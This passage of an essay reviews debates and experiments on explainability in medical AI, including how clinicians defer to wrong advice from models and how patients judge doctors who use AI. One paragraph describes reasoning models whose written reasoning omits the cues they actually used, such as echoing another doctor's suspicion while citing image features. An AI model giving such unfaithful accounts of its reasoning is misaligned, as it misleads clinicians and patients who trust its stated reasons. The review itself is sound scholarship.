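Chan's main opponent is the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine uses many treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. By this reasoning, if a good record was enough to justify using lithium, it should be enough for an AI model.

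Chan replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows her patient's symptoms, who took part in the trials and how often the treatment succeeded. With a black box, she gets a recommendation, perhaps with a percentage, and can't tell which facts about the patient led to it.

This reply exaggerates the difference. The doctor knows from the lithium trials that the drug worked in people like her patient, and she could learn from a good validation study that the model was right about such people. She doesn't know why in either case. But a lithium trial tests one drug for one illness, whereas a model that chooses among hundreds of treatments may recommend one that nobody has tried on anyone like her patient. London's analogy is therefore much more convincing for a model that only classifies spots as tumours or not.

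Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, makes a similar distinction. He borrows a case in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can list the side effects and say that the model is very accurate, but can't explain why this operation should have better results than the alternatives. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but argues that it isn't enough for those that doctor and patient should make together, because they need reasons to discuss.

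In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) explains why a percentage can leave a patient dissatisfied. Statistics describe groups, and any patient may be an outlier. A doctor uses her background knowledge to work out what the figures mean for a particular patient, who can question her reasons even if he doesn't understand all of the medicine. Funer thinks that accuracy is often enough, but that some decisions, perhaps most, also require transparency.

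Rubeis is closest to Chan and Holm here, since he demands that patients always understand their treatment. He doesn't say whether that requires knowing the grounds for the model's output. If it does, his standard is stricter than Chan's, because "always" makes no exception for patients in dire straits.

### Whether authority comes from a method

Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, reject the idea that better results could make a model an authority. They adopt Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor has authority because she has learned a good method of inquiry, not because she knows more truths. She can tell a patient what counts as a good reason to believe something and describe the state of the evidence.

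They describe medicine as forming hypotheses, testing them and looking for causes. Machine learning searches large amounts of data for correlations without needing a hypothesis, and those correlations may not hold elsewhere. They conclude that an accurate model lacks what gives doctors their authority and should remain a tool. In reply to London, they say that medicine tries to close the gaps in its knowledge of causes, for example through randomised trials. Like Alvarado, they hold that someone who accepts something merely because it works has a pragmatic reason for accepting it, not an epistemic one.

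A reliabilist will deny this. When a diagnostic model works, its diagnoses are true, and a long record of true diagnoses is a fully epistemic reason to trust it. Randomised trials don't clearly separate medicine from AI either, since a trial can show that a drug helps without showing how. Hospitals can run the same kind of trial on a model by randomly assigning some patients to doctors who use it and others to doctors who don't. If the patients in the AI group live longer, medicine's own method has shown that using the model helps.

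Kerasidou and Kerasidou could reply that authority then belongs to the trial and to the doctors who can interpret it. That seems right, but in practice those doctors might still follow the model. Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recently approved a skin cancer detection system that can also work autonomously.

Rubeis shares their premise that AI can't identify causes, but he doesn't base the doctor's authority on scientific method. In his account, the doctor's role depends more on responsibility and on the relationship with the patient, so a model that did identify causes would threaten that role less than it would in theirs.

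### Doctors who vouch for what they can't check

If the model is a tool, the doctor has to answer for it. Buhr and colleagues call it a "reliability gap" when neither doctor nor patient can independently verify that a system is reliable. The patient then depends on the doctor's word, and the doctor depends on developers and regulators. Buhr and colleagues apply Durán and Jongsma's indicators of reliability to three uses of AI to find out where such gaps arise. They leave out one indicator, expert knowledge, because they think it concerns the people around a system rather than the system itself.

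| Use | What the doctor can check, according to Buhr and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Detecting melanoma | She can examine the marked skin, understand the criteria and review past performance. |
| Predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease | She can judge whether a forecast is plausible, but only time will show whether it is accurate. |
| Psychotherapy by chatbot | She can judge whether the answers are plausible, but hardly whether they will help this patient or the next. |

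If the chatbot does badly, the patient may doubt the doctor's competence for having recommended it, and if it does well, he may prefer it to her. With Alzheimer's disease, she may have to stand by a forecast for years before anyone knows whether it was right. Onder, Rudra and colleagues take up this question of timing in *Trust Over Time*, since trust in medicine has traditionally grown through long contact between doctor and patient.

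Buhr and colleagues are too optimistic about melanoma, because a dermatologist who sees ten melanomas a year can't tell from her own practice whether the system finds 90% of them or 80%, a difference of one patient. She needs records from many clinics, and somebody has to collect and check them. Schmidt and Blatt argue that this is why most users must rely on certification. Even with certification, she still has to judge when her patients differ from those on whom the certifiers tested the system.

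Reliability gaps are a problem for Rubeis's principle that humans keep the final responsibility, because the principle doesn't give people the means to exercise that responsibility. His proposal that nurses help develop and choose the systems they use would narrow the gap somewhat, but a nurse on a selection committee can't measure a model's error rate by herself.

### Whether an approximate explanation is worth having

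Critics doubt that a post hoc explanation gives the doctor even something to check. Boris Babic and his co-authors call such explanations "fool's gold" because the rationalisations may be unrelated to how the model reached its output. Holm describes another danger, the interpretability gap. A heat map shows the radiologist which area influenced the output, and she supplies her own reason why. If she finds ragged edges suspicious, she will probably assume that the edge raised the score.

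Hatherley and colleagues reply that an inaccurate account can still be useful, as it often is in science. Holm's example is the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave but still helps people understand them. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets the doctor predict how the score would change for a different scan.

This is also the best answer to Durán and Jongsma's objection that the explaining program is itself opaque. People don't need to see inside the program if they can test its explanations. For example, if an explanation attributes most of the score to the size of the spot, engineers can shrink the spot in the image and see whether the score falls. If the explanations pass many such tests, reliabilists should accept them on the same terms as they accept the model.

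Hatherley and colleagues also point out that people rely on human experts' explanations, even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. This comparison is less persuasive, as one of their own examples shows. A manager rejects a technical improvement, citing a lack of money, but his real reason is that he fears losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason, but the manager's decision won't change when the money arrives. Similarly, a heat map that doesn't reflect how the model works may give the radiologist a respectable reason for this biopsy but mislead her about what the model will do with the next patient.

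They don't expect explanations to be enough on their own, so they want hospitals to combine them with what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who designed a system, why they made the choices they did and how they tried to avoid bias. Rubeis asks for almost the same information, but his stated conditions leave open whether a heat map adds anything to it. That depends on whether radiologists who see one overrule the model more often when it is wrong and less often when it is right, which philosophers can't find out by argument.

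## What experiments, surveys and interviews show about explanations and reliance

To test whether an explanation helps a radiologist overrule a model at the right times, researchers have to give doctors some wrong advice and compare those who see only the model's answer with those who also see an explanation. Much of the earlier research instead asked doctors how much they trusted the system.

### Trust ratings and accuracy

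*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review by Rosenbacke and his co-authors, covers this earlier research. Of the 778 articles they screened, only ten measured how explanations affected the trust of practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five of the studies and made no significant difference in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and some were tiny (one relied on a questionnaire completed by ten physicians).

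Rosenbacke warns that more trust isn't always better, because the AI may be wrong. Suppose a radiologist rates her trust in a model 3 out of 5 without heat maps and 4 out of 5 with them. If she now accepts more of its wrong readings as well as more of its correct ones, the heat maps have made the model more persuasive, but her trust may not match its accuracy any better.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose 40 lung cases each with an AI that explained itself through a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The doctors gave the highlighted text the highest trust ratings, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Their accuracy did depend on how often the AI was right: it was 97.5% with the more reliable version and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Scores that high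 left little room for any format to improve them. Every doctor got some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none.

### Correct and incorrect advice

A larger experiment comes close to the radiologist's situation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short history. A control group worked alone, while the others got advice from GPT-4 as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher on accuracy than the control group and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

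It is doubtful that the reasoning helped radiologists notice more of the model's errors than a bare diagnosis did, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw a bare diagnosis followed 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the few words accompanying it were correct. The reasoning seems more useful for getting radiologists to accept correct diagnoses, which they did 91 to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81 to 90% of the time with a bare diagnosis.

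The model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't, so the radiologists who saw reasoning got slightly better advice. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant in the cases where the model was right in every group or wrong in every group. Each group saw only a handful of wrong diagnoses, so one unusual case could shift the results a good deal.

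The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Radiologists who received the list adopted the model's first choice in 63 to 80% of the cases where that choice was wrong. Doctors routinely think in lists of this kind, so a familiar format does not guarantee that they will read the output critically.

Some of this agreement with wrong advice would have happened anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared physicians who saw an AI's suggestions with physicians from whom the researchers hid them. When the AI was wrong, physicians who saw its suggestions made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations, and those who didn't made it in 19 of 47. The difference could be due to chance. A misleading case can lead a doctor and a model to the same error independently, so counting shared errors overstates how often the model caused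 them.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, isolated the effect of the explanation better. They had 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital choose drugs for 15 patients each. All of them got advice from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, but only half saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and made students more confident.

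An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy without helping anyone detect an error. If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time. A hospital that looked only at the average would consider them a success, even though they might make decisions less accurate for patients with unusual illnesses, if those were the cases the model got wrong.

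Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar pattern among 623 lay people. Each judged 12 photographs of moles, some of them melanomas, with an AI that was right about ten. The changes in their accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| What they saw besides the photograph | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
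| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation by a language model as well | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This is a problem for Rubeis's hope of empowered patients. Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole gets the most readable kind of explanation but has the least knowledge to check it.

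Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time before they saw any advice, so their accuracy could not fall much. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence for the value of expertise. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

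The physicians gained most from a bare prediction and least from a language model's explanation, although the difference was not significant. With the explanations, however, their confidence correlated better with their accuracy (0.49, against 0.08 without AI). This can help a doctor recognize when to order another test or ask a colleague, a benefit that accuracy scores alone don't measure.

The physicians' expertise also protected them less when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. With a language model's explanation, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researchers hadn't expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy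 rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice.

Some results are more favourable to explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, counts 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. However, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis, not limited to medicine, in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement. Explanations can evidently help clinicians reject errors in some settings, but a particular explanation needs to be tested with wrong advice before anyone assumes that it does.

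### Reasons written by a language model

In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* (2025), Zohny argued that language models ease the black box worry. His example is AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients and plans their care. It writes out the steps behind its recommendations and cites clinical guidelines for them, which Zohny calls "reasoning transparency". Doctors often can't explain their own intuitions so fully. A doctor can read AMIE's reasons and dispute them, as she might with a colleague, although the network's inner workings are no easier to follow than before.

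In a blinded comparison on simulated patients, reviewers found that 89 to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75 to 81% of those by primary care physicians. The reviewers said they would want AMIE's plan for themselves or their family in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%. This is evidence of reliability, which Durán and Jongsma would welcome, but it doesn't show that the reasons AMIE wrote down were the ones that led to its plans.

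Zohny concedes the point, citing work by the AI company Anthropic which suggests that reasoning models can rely on cues they don't mention. For example, a model might read in a patient's notes that another doctor suspects cancer, adopt that suspicion, and then justify it by describing the edge of the spot. A radiologist would take this for an independent second opinion, when it only repeated the first doctor's suspicion. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that in medicine an explanation must accurately reflect the reasons behind a model's decision. Reasoning of this kind would fail that test even though it reads well.

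Writing out reasons may still improve a model's answers. Zohny reports that models that do so invent facts less often in this context, in 0.7% of cases compared with more than 5% for models that don't. So a hospital could have good grounds for preferring a model that reasons step by step, even if the model's text is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

It is also unclear how closely doctors check the text. In the radiology experiment, doctors who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted 90.8% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was correct and 94.0% when it was faulty. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links written-out reasoning to people's tendency to assume the model knows more than they do and defer to it, but calls the evidence from general use largely anecdotal.

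Because the reasoning may be a rationalisation, Zohny suggests giving more weight to the citations, which a doctor can look up. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined how physicians use them. They had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from a system called CORA with its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The cases in which exactly one side was right at first show how they used the citations:

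| | Physicians gave up a wrong answer for CORA's correct one | Physicians gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No source seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians had reason to pay attention to the sources, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought that a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer almost as readily as a mistaken one. The second column covers only 48 decisions, and nobody assigned the supportive sources at random, so the questions on which they misled people may have been harder. Even so, checking a citation isn't enough, because a guideline can fully support a treatment for a disease that the patient doesn't have.

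### Deferring to advice or adapting it

The same figures give some support to Hatherley's view that doctors will have to defer to better models. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements in the table, or 78%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of them, or 64%, so they would have done better by deferring every time. But these were written questions, and the physicians had no patient who could give them information the system lacked.

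In another experiment, doctors who always deferred to the AI would have done very badly. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, and a panel of experts rated every possible treatment.

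Physicians who saw the model's single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a similar option instead, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and this was often a good choice. A few wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. The experiment varied the form of the advice and didn't test explanations.

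This is the closest these experiments come to what Rubeis means by AI as an enabler, because the physicians used the recommendation to inform their own judgement rather than to replace or supervise it. It also shows that a doctor may learn little about a particular patient from a model's good overall record, since the sepsis model did worst in the sort of case where she would most want help.

Doctors may not learn to recognize an AI's errors from experience alone. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found, in the words of its full title, that physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". The study used simplified yes-or-no treatment decisions, and participants didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. If the result holds in hospitals, someone other than the treating doctor needs to keep the record of a model's errors.

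### How patients judge doctors who use AI

Rubeis considers trust between people vital to medicine, and surveys suggest that AI can damage it even when the advice is the same. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports two preregistered studies with 2,280 participants. The researchers attributed identical medical advice to an AI, a human physician, or a physician working with AI. Participants thought the advice less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to AI, with or without a physician, and they were less willing to follow it.

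The words were the same, so the lower empathy ratings can't be due to anything the AI wrote. People seem to care whether somebody meant the words, which fits Rubeis's claim that AI cannot supply an empathetic relationship. The studies don't show that patients recover less well without such a relationship. They do suggest that keeping a human in charge, as he demands, may not be enough to restore patients' confidence, because the physician working with AI got lower ratings too.

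Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde extended this to the doctors themselves in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, which AlphaGalileo's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* summarises. More than 1,200 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors, some of which included an extra sentence saying that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Doctors who were said to use AI seemed less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, even if they used it only for paperwork. Yet Rubeis wants AI, as an enabler, to take over time-consuming tasks. The researchers advise doctors to tell patients that AI leaves more time for them, but this may not reassure patients who suspect, as Rubeis does, that hospitals will cut staff instead.

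Neither survey involved a real illness or a doctor the participants knew. Patients may accept AI in practice while thinking slightly less of it. *Beyond the algorithm* surveyed men having prostate MRI scans, and most accepted AI if a radiologist worked with it. Rubeis leaves open which humans are responsible, but these men held the hospital most responsible, followed by the radiologist who signed the report and then the developers.

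The surveys also conflict with the experiment on moles, in which lay people followed wrong advice from an AI and tended to trust a language model's explanations whether they were good or poor. People may distrust advice labelled as AI but believe a particular explanation that sounds right. The surveys also asked for opinions about advice, while the experiment recorded what people did with it. A low rating in a survey therefore doesn't show that people won't rely too much on AI advice.

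### What doctors and patients ask for

Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, interviewed 40 people about a tool for predicting survival with an implanted heart pump and analysed 38 of the interviews, with 18 patients, 14 physicians and six nurse coordinators. Most interviewees talked about accuracy and whether the tool had been trained on data from relevant patients. They cared much less about how the algorithm worked. One physician said of such a tool, "if it works well then it works well". Some physicians would accept about 70% accuracy, while others wanted 90% or more.

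The researchers distinguish "source" explainability, which concerns the data, from "functional" explainability, which concerns the computation. Rubeis's questions about who built a system and on what data are mostly about source explainability, so these patients and physicians share his priorities. But physicians also said that explanations could help in communicating risks to patients, and that they mattered more when an estimate contradicted the physician's own judgement. A description of the training data won't solve this reconciliation problem. The tool was still in early development, so the interviews record what people expected to want from it.

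In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, Starke, Gille and colleagues (2025) report a similar view from an international panel of 18 experts. The panel began with a workshop in Lausanne in 2022, considered five uses of AI, and concluded that trust depends heavily on the setting and the people involved. The paper also cites evidence that physicians don't necessarily mind an unexplained diagnostic system if it has been properly validated and comes with other detailed information.

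One of the panel's examples is a system that reports on normal chest X-rays by itself and passes the rest to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it caught 99.8% of the abnormal ones but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones. A hospital could rely on it to clear scans and have a radiologist read the rest, without an explanation in either case. But the panel is weak independent support for reliabilism, because eight of its members were philosophers, only four had a medical background, and Karin Jongsma, Durán's co-author, led the work on this example.

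Interviews are least reliable for finding out how much doctors defer to AI. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), most of the German general practice trainees interviewed insisted that they made the decisions themselves. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three admitted that an answer had nearly swayed them too far, and some thought that younger colleagues were more at risk. The physicians who gave up correct answers for CORA's might well have said the same as most of the trainees. To find out whether its radiologists defer too much, a hospital will have to compare their readings from before and after they see the model's score with later biopsy results.
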